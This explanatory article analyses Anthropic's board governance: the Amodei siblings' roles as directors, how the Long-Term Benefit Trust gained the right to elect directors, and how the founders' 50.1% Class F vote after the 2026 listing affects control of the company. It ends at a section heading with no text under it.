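# Dario and Daniela Amodei as Founders and Directors on Anthropic's Board

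## The two founders, the company and its seven-seat board

Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings and two of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence models. Dario is the chief executive and sits on the board of directors. Daniela is the president and chairs the board, which oversees the company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive.

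Before founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Daniela Amodei was its vice president of safety and policy. Both left in 2020, and Anthropic was operating by early 2021. It went public in November 2026, which, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026), put seven former OpenAI employees at the head of one of the world's most valuable companies. In the same week, *Dispatch from Anthropic* (Cox, 2026) called Daniela Amodei one of the most powerful people in AI. How much of that power comes from her seat on the board depends on rules that few companies share.

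The siblings probably joined the board at or near the company's founding, since founders usually make up a new company's first board. They were certainly on it by February 2026, when Anthropic named the finance executive Chris Liddell as a director and listed both siblings among the existing members. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) dates the appointment to 13 February.

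It is harder to say when Daniela Amodei became chair. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public offering, on 26 October 2026, and the cover lists her as "President and Chairperson". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, had called her cofounder and president five days earlier, as had Anthropic (2026) in July. She may already have been chair for years, since press releases and news stories often leave out board titles.

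### What directors, executives and stockholders decide

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so by law its business is managed under the direction of its board. Boards rarely manage day to day. They hire and replace the chief executive, set senior pay, approve budgets and large transactions, and issue stock. Executives decide nearly everything else, using authority the board has delegated and can take back. Stockholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets the classes of stock and who elects which directors. The board has to propose most of these changes before stockholders can vote on them.

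The Amodeis are executives, directors and stockholders, and each role carries different powers and duties. As chief executive, Dario Amodei can instruct staff to delay a product. As a director, he cannot instruct anyone. He has a vote at board meetings, and only a decision of the board as a whole binds the company. A stockholder may generally vote out of self-interest, but a director owes the company and its stockholders duties of care and loyalty, and stockholders can sue over a breach.

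A board seat also gives a director access to information. Delaware directors may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, a much wider right than an ordinary stockholder has. They receive papers before meetings, question management and can ask colleagues to take up a subject. This access is a large part of the job's value for an outside director, but it adds little for the Amodeis because they run the company. Instead, their seats give them a vote on matters that management cannot settle alone, including those that concern management itself.

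The chair has one vote, like every other director. Delaware's corporation statute gives the post no special powers, so its influence comes from a company's bylaws and from custom. A chair typically presides over meetings, settles the agenda with the chief executive, and can call a meeting between the scheduled ones. Control of the agenda affects which questions the directors consider, how early they see them, and whether they are asked to choose among options or approve a plan already made.

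Before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive had the casting vote, an extra vote that breaks a tie. In some organisations the chair has this vote.

### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

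Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest they balance. If the board held back a profitable model because it judged the model dangerous, a stockholder would struggle to show a breach of duty. The same would probably be true if the board released the model because it judged that staying at the frontier served humanity better. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

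Owning stock does not by itself disqualify a director from balancing safety against profit, which matters because both founders have very large holdings. The company's legal form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but only weakly compels them to, and courts will seldom second-guess their decisions. In practice, the constraints on the board depend mostly on who the directors are and who can remove them.

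### The seats before the listing

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and three groups filled them before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous reader of the company's certificate, is the fullest public account and describes the position on 7 October 2026.

| Who elected the director | Director | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic |
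| Common stockholders | Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic and chair of the board |
| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, a venture capital firm |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company |
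| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Vacant | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2026 |

Common stock is the kind that founders and employees usually hold. Investors bought preferred stock in Anthropic's private funding rounds, and it carried its own board seat. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes the directors in four of the seven seats. This right first covered a minority of the board and grew in stages to cover a majority.

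The table's entry for Liddell rests on inference. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Hastings, but its announcement about Liddell did not name the body that chose him, and loops assigned him to the trust by elimination. Anthropic later said that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's choices a majority of the board, which then had seven members. Since the Amodeis and Razavi held seats filled by stockholders, that majority had to be Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

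Kreps resigned in May 2026, loops presumed over a conflict of interest, and in early October the trust had still not chosen a successor. The empty seat made it easier for the Amodeis to win a board vote. On a full board, the siblings need the votes of two other directors. On a board of six they needed only one, because three votes made a tie, which the chief executive could break if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The trust's appointees were now half of the sitting directors and no longer a majority. The trust could have restored that majority at any time by electing a fourth director, and loops urged it to do so.

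A simple majority of the board could issue stock that the certificate already authorised. But some share issues, such as those under a new employee stock plan, triggered anti-dilution protections for existing investors unless Razavi, the director elected by the preferred stockholders, approved. Earlier versions of the certificate also required the consent of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board for certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement.

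The vacancy probably lasted until the stock began trading. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists no new director between the filing of the registration statement on 26 October and the start of the investor roadshow on 10 November. The listing moved the other three seats to a general stockholder vote, in which a company made up of the co-founders holds 50.1%.

### Why neither sibling is an independent director

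An independent director has no tie to the company's management that would interfere with the director's judgment. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, whose independence test includes some fixed exclusions. A director does not count as independent if the company has employed them within the past three years, or if a close relative, including a sibling, has been one of its executive officers in that period.

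Each of the Amodeis fails on both grounds. If Daniela Amodei gave up the presidency and stayed on as chair, she would still not qualify, and waiting three years would not help while her brother remained chief executive. Both are executive directors, meaning directors who also work in the company's management.

The other four sitting directors work elsewhere. The exchange's independence test mainly concerns ties to management, so a partner in a firm that owns a large block of stock can pass it. Anthropic applies a stricter standard to the trustees who elect most of the directors. The trustees hold no equity and are independent of investors as well as management. The directors do not necessarily meet that standard.

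Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic told investors that it is a controlled company, though its audit committee must still consist of independent directors. The trust's four seats do more than Nasdaq's rules to secure an outside majority on the board.

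Corporate governance guidelines commonly recommend that the chair and the chief executive be different people. Britain's code for listed companies advises this, and also advises that the chair be independent on appointment. Anthropic follows the first half of that advice. One advantage is that two people prepare the board's business where one might have done it alone. Another is that if the chief executive fell ill or left suddenly, the chair would already know the company in detail. The chair may also be able to tell the chief executive things that a subordinate without her standing would keep quiet.

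The arrangement weakens supervision. The main reason to separate the posts of chair and chief executive is to let someone outside management lead the directors when they judge the chief executive's work, pay and future. Daniela Amodei is also president, a post that ordinarily reports to the chief executive, so she chairs the board that oversees her brother while he oversees her in her other job. Delaware judges take such family ties seriously. In *Harbor Finance Partners v. Huizenga* (1999), the Court of Chancery found reason to doubt that a director could impartially consider a lawsuit against his brother-in-law. Outsiders have less reason to rely on Daniela's judgment of Dario than on an unrelated chair's, even if neither sibling would act badly.

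### The case for founders on the board, and against

The usual argument for keeping founders on a board is their knowledge, and it has some force at Anthropic. Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi built their careers in entertainment, corporate finance, medicine and venture capital. None of them came up through AI research, as Dario Amodei did. When the board has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the outside directors depend heavily on what management tells them, and it helps to have someone present who can follow the whole technical argument. But executives can attend meetings and answer questions without being directors, so their knowledge alone doesn't justify giving them votes.

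Continuity of mission is a better argument for the founders' board seats. Between February and May 2026, two directors joined the board and one left, while the founders stayed. People who set up a company for a stated purpose may defend that purpose when newer directors or the stock market would neglect it. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) quotes a similar claim from the prospectus, in which the company says it believes its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise objects that public stockholders must take this on faith because they cannot vote the arrangement down. That objection applies more to the founders' 50.1% vote than to the seats themselves, because it has less force when other people can remove a founder from the board.

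Anthropic also created the trust to guard the mission, so the founders' seats are a second safeguard, and their value depends on how well the trust does its job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anyone who agrees has a reason to want Dario Amodei voting on safety questions, even if textbooks recommend independent directors.

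The case against executives serving on the board is that they end up overseeing themselves. The Amodeis' pay and performance are the obvious examples, but the problem is broader in a public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company can judge management by profit, which is measurable. Whether Anthropic has struck the right balance between revenue and the long-term benefit of humanity is a matter of judgment, and the Amodeis hold two of the board's votes on how well they and the other executives have done so.

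The Amodeis' two seats can matter a lot in a vote to dismiss Dario as chief executive. His own dismissal would presumably count as a conflict of interest, so before the listing he could not have used the casting vote to save himself. He might not have needed it, because a motion requires a majority and a three-to-three split on the six-member board of October 2026 would have left him in office. If he had stood aside, as directors commonly do when their own job is at issue, the trust's three appointees could have removed him by three votes to two. If the fourth trust seat had been filled, the trust's appointees could have removed him even if he voted.

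## How the trust gained the right to elect most directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors since November 2024. It first used the right in full in April 2026, and one of the directors it had elected resigned the next month. The directors it elects are called Class T directors. Even a full set of four would not give the trustees control of a board vote, because trustees can elect and remove directors but cannot tell them how to vote. Class T directors owe the same duties as any other directors.

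### The schedule of phased election rights

Anthropic's 2021 Series A funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, outside lawyers helped the company redesign the committee as a trust. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock for the trust alone. The trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. That share has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

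In September 2023, Anthropic publicly explained the arrangement in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It promised that the trust's right to elect directors would grow as time passed and the company raised money, and would cover a majority of the board within four years. The right started small because Anthropic wanted room to correct an experimental structure and thought a young company works best without too many people to consult.

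A month later, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside counsel who had drafted the arrangement, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. The dates were in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can buy a copy of from Delaware. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, obtained it in June 2024. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that the trust's right would rise to two seats in July 2024 and to three in November.

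The trust would gain its third seat, and with it the right to elect most directors, on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The funding condition applied first, in November 2024, two and a half years before the fixed date. The board must therefore have made its determination in about March 2024, the month in which Amazon committed another $2.75 billion.

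Anthropic later enlarged the board from five seats to seven and gave the trust the right to fill four of them. The board had six directors by February 2026, so it had expanded by then. Many accounts don't reflect these changes. As late as October 2026, Kahn said the trust would "eventually" have a majority.

### How the trust used the right

| Date | What changed | Seats the trust could fill | Founders' votes | Investors' votes | Trust's votes |
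|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Trust's right grows | 2 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Trust's right grows | 3 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | Probably 4 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

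The table shows sitting directors' votes, grouped by who elected the directors, and excludes the casting vote. The investors' vote belongs to Yasmin Razavi, the director they elected.

The trust was slow to elect directors. Stein-Perlman wrote that it had planned to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Jay Kreps until May 2024, eight months later. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy left the board at the same time. The trust could elect a second director from July 2024 but took ten months to choose Reed Hastings. It could elect a third from November 2024 but took fifteen months to choose Chris Liddell. Its directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined, and they kept that majority for less than two months.

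For part of this period, one of the Amodeis apparently held a seat that the trust had the right to fill. Under the certificate that Stein-Perlman read, the common stockholders would elect only one of the five directors after November 2024, and the preferred stockholders one more. Yet both siblings stayed on the board. Unless Anthropic had since amended this part of the certificate, the trust could have replaced one of them, and either chose not to or elected that sibling itself. When the board grew to seven seats, the common stockholders had two, enough for both Amodeis, so the trust reached its majority without either founder having to leave.

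Slow appointments helped the founders in ordinary votes. From May 2024 to May 2025 the board had only four sitting directors: the siblings, Razavi and Kreps. The certificate in force by March 2025 gave Dario Amodei, as chief executive, the casting vote in a tie, so the siblings could carry a vote without anyone else if they agreed. After Hastings joined, they needed one more vote.

The delays may have innocent explanations. Good directors for a company like Anthropic are scarce, many candidates have business connections to it or its rivals, and the trust itself was short of trustees for much of the period. But the trustees presumably knew who benefited from a tie, and a body set up to check management would normally treat an empty seat as urgent.

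A majority of directors was also not enough for some decisions. Earlier certificates could require 61% when Razavi did not consent, but three directors out of five make only 60%, and four out of seven make 57%. On those matters, the Class T directors would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis to vote with them. The list of matters was confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether it included dismissing the chief executive. In October 2026, loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave Razavi some powers.

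### The board after Kreps resigned

Kreps's resignation left three Class T directors, equal in number to the Amodeis and Razavi. Nobody has reported a vote in which these two groups opposed each other, and Razavi might well have sided with the outside directors. The table shows what would have happened if the two groups had disagreed.

| Motion | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion that the Amodeis and Razavi support | 3 | 3 | Passes on Dario Amodei's casting vote |
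| Ordinary motion that the Class T directors support | 3 | 3 | Fails on his casting vote |
| Motion to dismiss him, if he votes | 3 | 3 | Fails for lack of a majority |
| Motion to dismiss him, if he stands aside | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| Motion to dismiss him, if the trust first fills its empty seat | 4 | 3 | Passes |

When the chief executive had a conflict of interest, he lost his casting vote but kept his ordinary one. This protected the company when he wanted the board to approve something for him, such as a pay rise, because a tie would defeat the proposal. It helped much less when he wanted no change, as in a vote on his own dismissal, since a tie would leave him in office.

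Daniela Amodei's vote mattered as much as her brother's. If both had stood aside, the Class T directors would have won by three votes to one. The conflict rule for the casting vote applied only to the chief executive, so whether Daniela stood aside would have depended on the general law of directors' duties and her own judgment.

The trustees could have ended any deadlock by filling the empty seat, but they probably left it vacant for about six months, until the listing. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the Class T directors would be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That wording is accurate even when a seat is empty, but a reader could easily take it to mean a majority of the directors who vote.

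Apart from electing directors, the trust had few ways to intervene. The certificate entitles it to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the shares. Under the 2023 version, the company had to give the trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock carrying half of the votes. According to published readings of the certificate, the trustees learn of a decision in time to object, but would then have to act through the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, which is a stronger power than those readings support.

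### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board, which included both Amodeis, picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Founders often choose the first trustees when they set up a trust or foundation, but here it meant that the directors chose the people who would oversee them.

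Sitting trustees choose all new trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and are paid only for their time. The company has described no rule that lets it veto a candidate, but Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in January that trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic". This duty to consult may matter a good deal because the trustees number five or fewer, work closely with the company, and may be reluctant to appoint somebody its chief executive dislikes.

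Trustees also rely on Anthropic for information. They may request whatever they reasonably need, but the company can withhold material for certain purposes, including protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees with technical expertise would be better able to notice what was missing. The two founding trustees best known for work on AI risk, Matheny and Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024. In October 2026 the trustees were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty.

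Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to Anthropic is the hardest fact to reconcile with the trust's independence. Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became a trustee in January 2026 and was serving when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, wrote that he would report to Daniela Amodei. As a trustee, he had helped choose the directors who oversee her.

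There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, and he gave up his seat when he took the job. His experience in government was clearly relevant to the new role. The worry is that the prospect of a similar job could influence the remaining trustees. Anthropic bars them from holding its stock so that they have nothing to gain by pleasing the company, but a senior job there could be worth far more than a trustee's pay. Regulators face the same problem when officials leave for the firms they supervised, and some governments impose a waiting period. A waiting period for departing trustees would do Anthropic little harm beyond occasionally preventing a good hire.

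### Whether stockholders could override the trust

The best-known criticism of the trust is that it might have no real power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had called this power a "failsafe" and said only that it required large supermajorities. Amazon and Google might together hold most of the votes needed.

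The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained the following month gave the thresholds. There were two ways to reach them, and the figures rose in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its third seat:

| Whose approval was needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By group: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| By group: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
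| By group: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or instead: all voting stock except the trust's | 75% | 85% |

Approval by group required all three groups to agree. An amendment to the certificate also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, or six directors on a full board of seven, so two Class T directors could have blocked it.

These figures make the founders more important than the original criticism suggested. Outside investors could not complete the vote by group without them, and could reach 85% of all votes against the founders' wishes only if the founders held no more than 15%. The override was therefore of little use to investors who wanted to free the company from a trust that the founders supported. It was more useful when founders and investors agreed, which is also when the trust would have been weakest.

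The worry about Amazon and Google has mostly gone away because neither held voting shares. Stein-Perlman had also feared a clause allowing the company and long-standing groups of stockholders to "enforce" the trust, which might have let them control the trustees. The ordinary explanation for the clause is that the trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if trustees broke its rules, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name others who can. In later comments, Stein-Perlman passed on advice to this effect but remained somewhat suspicious, tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable", and still wanted the trust agreement published.

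Others have weighed the override differently. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, though it noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reported a milder defence from supporters, who argue that ignoring well-known trustees would damage the company's reputation. That is probably true of Bernanke, but it helps only if a disagreement becomes public, and trustees who care about their relationship with the company may prefer to keep it private.

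Accounts also differed on which documents let stockholders overrule the trust. loops found nothing in the certificate of September 2026 that let other stockholders do so. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so loops presumed that any way of dissolving the trust lay in the unpublished trust agreement. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, had written that the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts could all be amended under the same rules, including by a supermajority of stockholders. Their account is the safer guide to what the arrangement was meant to do, though Anthropic may have changed the certificate since 2023. loops also noticed references to a private voting agreement, which might have restricted whom the trust could elect.

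Anthropic published many of these documents with its registration statement on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and five charter and bylaw documents among the exhibits. It does not list a separate voting agreement, but such agreements commonly end when a private company goes public.

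Publication resolved the complaint about secrecy. It came three years after Anthropic announced the trust and less than a month before the public could buy the company's stock. The listing also changed who could override the trust. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

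## The co-founders' 50.1% vote after the stock market listing

Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Just before that, it issued a single Class F share to a company made up of seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and has no economic value. The trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. The founders gained control of one more board seat, which private investors used to fill, and can now block almost anything that needs stockholders' approval.

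### How the founders cast the vote

A company called the Founder LLC holds the share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its initial members as the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina that it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

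In a general vote, the founders who remain in the LLC decide how to cast the Class F votes, which make up 50.1% of the total. If a majority of them agree, all the Class F votes go the same way and settle the outcome. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the votes of Class A, the stock sold to the public with one vote a share. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so the Class A holders decide the matter.

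Each sibling has one voice among seven. Together they need two of the other five founders, but they will need fewer as colleagues leave:

| Founders left in the LLC | Votes that make a majority | Other founders the Amodeis need |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

The table assumes that both siblings stay and agree. Once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, the share ceases to exist.

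The founders must keep a small part of their stock to retain their voting power. Lichtenberg, citing the October filing, reported that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares and could give away 98% of them. That leaves a minimum of about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price of $83.

Dario Amodei's full holding was worth about $20 billion at that price. It is roughly 1.4% of the company, an estimate based on Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, whose 846.8 million shares make up about 5%. He also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which Rijo found among the exhibits to the filing. Those votes cannot affect the outcome while most of the founders agree, because the Class F share carries more votes than all the Class A stock combined. They would matter if the founders deadlocked or the Class F share ended.

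### What the share decides

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed, divides votes and economic value among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | General vote | Other voting rights | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% together | None of note | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few listed matters | No |
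| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% | None of note | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | Only where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found the same division of power in the final prospectus, where the general vote fills three board seats and the trust fills four. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, but their Class N stock gives them no say in choosing directors. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes Class A stock, but the whole class still has only 49.9% of the vote.

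The Amodeis hold two of the three seats filled by the general vote. Since the siblings have only two votes in the LLC, they need the support of at least two other founders to keep those seats. Under Delaware's usual rules, a majority of the vote can also remove a director before a term ends, so four of the other five founders could remove either sibling.

The general vote also covers mergers, changes to the certificate of incorporation and proposals from stockholders. US law also gives stockholders of listed companies an advisory vote on executive pay. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). In future votes on his pay, the LLC he belongs to will cast most of the votes.

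The 50.1% vote lets the co-founders block a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, but they cannot put either to a vote without the board. The vote also does not let them issue stock, approve a budget, release a model or appoint a chief executive.

Bylaws may be an exception. Delaware law lets stockholders amend them without the board's agreement, though many listed companies require more than a simple majority. Bylaws usually govern how a board calls meetings and forms committees, so if the co-founders had enough votes to amend them, they would have some influence over how the trust's directors work.

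### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from several rules on independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, attributes Anthropic's controlled-company status to the trust's power to elect most of the board rather than to the founders' 50.1% vote. If that is right, Anthropic could keep the exemptions even after the Class F share ends.

Anthropic uses at least one of these exemptions. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees, but Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating and governance committee. The company has less need for the exemption from having a majority of independent directors, because Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and probably Razavi are independent and outnumber the Amodeis.

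The company has also given outside directors posts that partly offset the siblings' positions. In late October, Hastings was lead independent director, a role that typically includes chairing meetings of the outside directors without management. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee.

### The designated director

The trust reportedly has less control over one of its four seats, the "designated" seat, than over the other three. The nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of a new director for this seat, and can block the trust from removing the designated director without cause. In either case, employees vote on the matter, presumably with their Class E stock, which they lose if they join a rival. Zinner likewise found that one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval.

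This rule makes Daniela Amodei's place on the committee much more important because she, as Anthropic's president, has a vote on whether to challenge a choice made by the body meant to oversee management. If the committee consisted of independent directors, a refusal would come from people outside management. The committee also gets advance notice when the trustees appoint a new trustee.

She probably cannot refuse the trust's choice alone, because committees usually act by majority. On a committee of two, however, she could hold up the choice with a tied vote if the trust needs the committee's approval. If the committee must instead vote to refuse, she would need her colleague's support.

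The founders could in principle use this rule to gain a majority of the board, though this is an inference from the rules and nobody has reported an attempt. The founders' share elects three of the seven directors, so they need one more vote. If the designated director came to agree with the founders and the trust tried to remove that director, the committee could refuse. If the employees backed the refusal, the director would stay and the founders' side would have four votes.

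Blocking a new appointment would help the co-founders less, because it might leave the seat empty, and three votes out of six would not be a majority. But directors of Delaware companies normally stay in office until someone succeeds them, so blocking a replacement could also extend the term of a director the co-founders liked.

This route has limits. The trust would have chosen the designated director and could still remove them for cause, and the director need not side with anyone. The founders would also have to win over employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission and might trust the trustees more than management on safety. But those employees work for the Amodeis, who have a large say in hiring and promotion.

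The designated-director rule supports Mowshowitz's reading that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but only for one seat. That seat is enough to turn a minority into a majority, though the rule does not let founders and employees replace the trust's other three directors. They might be able to do more by changing the trust's terms, which large majorities of stockholders could do before the listing. If Anthropic kept that power for stockholders and counts the Class F votes, outside investors can no longer use it without the founders.

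### If the trust's directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei

On a full board, the four Class T directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three. The Founder LLC could not stop them, because stockholders do not vote on who is chief executive. He would remain a director unless the founders removed him, and would keep his say in the LLC's decisions unless losing his job also ended his membership.

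If the designated director sided with Dario Amodei, the motion would fail by four votes to three, and the trust would have to find a replacement before trying again. The committee could then refuse the change and refer it to the employees. Daniela Amodei would have an obvious conflict of interest in that decision, and a court might scrutinize it closely if she took part. If the employees supported her brother, he would probably keep his job.

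OpenAI's experience suggests that employees without a formal vote can help reverse a decision that the board has the legal power to make. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, accusing him of not being consistently candid. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

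In a crisis like OpenAI's, Anthropic's investors would have less leverage than OpenAI's did, because its largest outside owners have no general vote and the company raised about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. But some shareholders are also suppliers that provide financing under contract, which may give them leverage that their shares do not. Anthropic's employees would have more leverage than OpenAI's did, since they may have a formal say over one director as well as the ability to resign.

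The trust's directors would know this history. Fortune reported in June on a paper arguing that OpenAI's directors harmed investors and undermined the mission they were trying to protect. A board that accepted that argument might wait too long to dismiss a chief executive. It might also prepare better, by explaining its reasons to employees and having a credible successor ready.

### If the founders wanted a merger or charter change that the trust opposed

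Suppose another company offered to merge with Anthropic, and the founders wanted to accept but the trustees did not. The Class F share could carry the stockholder vote, but the board would have to approve the merger first. If all four Class T directors opposed it, the board would reject it by four votes to three.

The trustees could not order their directors to vote no, though. If one of the four thought the merger was good for the company and its mission, the merger would pass the board, and the founders could then approve it as stockholders. The trustees might try to replace that director before the vote, but if the director held the designated seat, the committee and the employees could hinder the replacement.

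A change to the certificate would go through much the same process, but the trust would have an extra protection. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. Since the trust holds the only Class T share, it could probably veto an amendment that took away its power to elect directors. It might not get a separate vote on an amendment that weakened the company's public purpose without changing the Class T share's rights. The trust would then have to rely on the directors it elected to stop the amendment.

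If the trust's directors favoured a merger that most of the founders opposed, the board could approve it by four votes to three, but the Class F share would give the founders enough votes to defeat it on their own.

### If the founders split or left

All seven founders worked together at OpenAI and left to start Anthropic, so a lasting split may seem unlikely. A deadlock would also require an unusual split, since seven people who all vote yes or no always form a majority. One founder would have to abstain while the others divided three to three, or the founders would have to split over several candidates for a seat. If one founder departed, a three-to-three tie among the remaining six would be enough to cause a deadlock.

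The Class A holders would then decide the matter. The founders would have about 15% of that vote if all their stock counted, but a divided group's votes would partly cancel out. Pension funds, index funds and other large investors could choose a director at a company where they normally have no influence. The founders therefore have good reason to settle disputes among themselves before a vote.

Founders' departures would have a more lasting effect. If five founders left and the siblings stayed, the Class F share would end 90 days later and Class A holders would elect three of the directors. The Amodeis would need those stockholders' support to keep their seats. Because the trust would still elect the other four directors, Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

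Public stockholders would not gain all three seats at once. According to KSL, the board would divide into three groups of similar size after the Class F share ended, each serving a three-year term. Only two or three of the seven seats would come up for election in a typical year. Staggering elections this way makes hostile takeovers harder, but most large US companies have given it up because it also makes directors less responsive to stockholders.

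### The company's reasons and investors' objections

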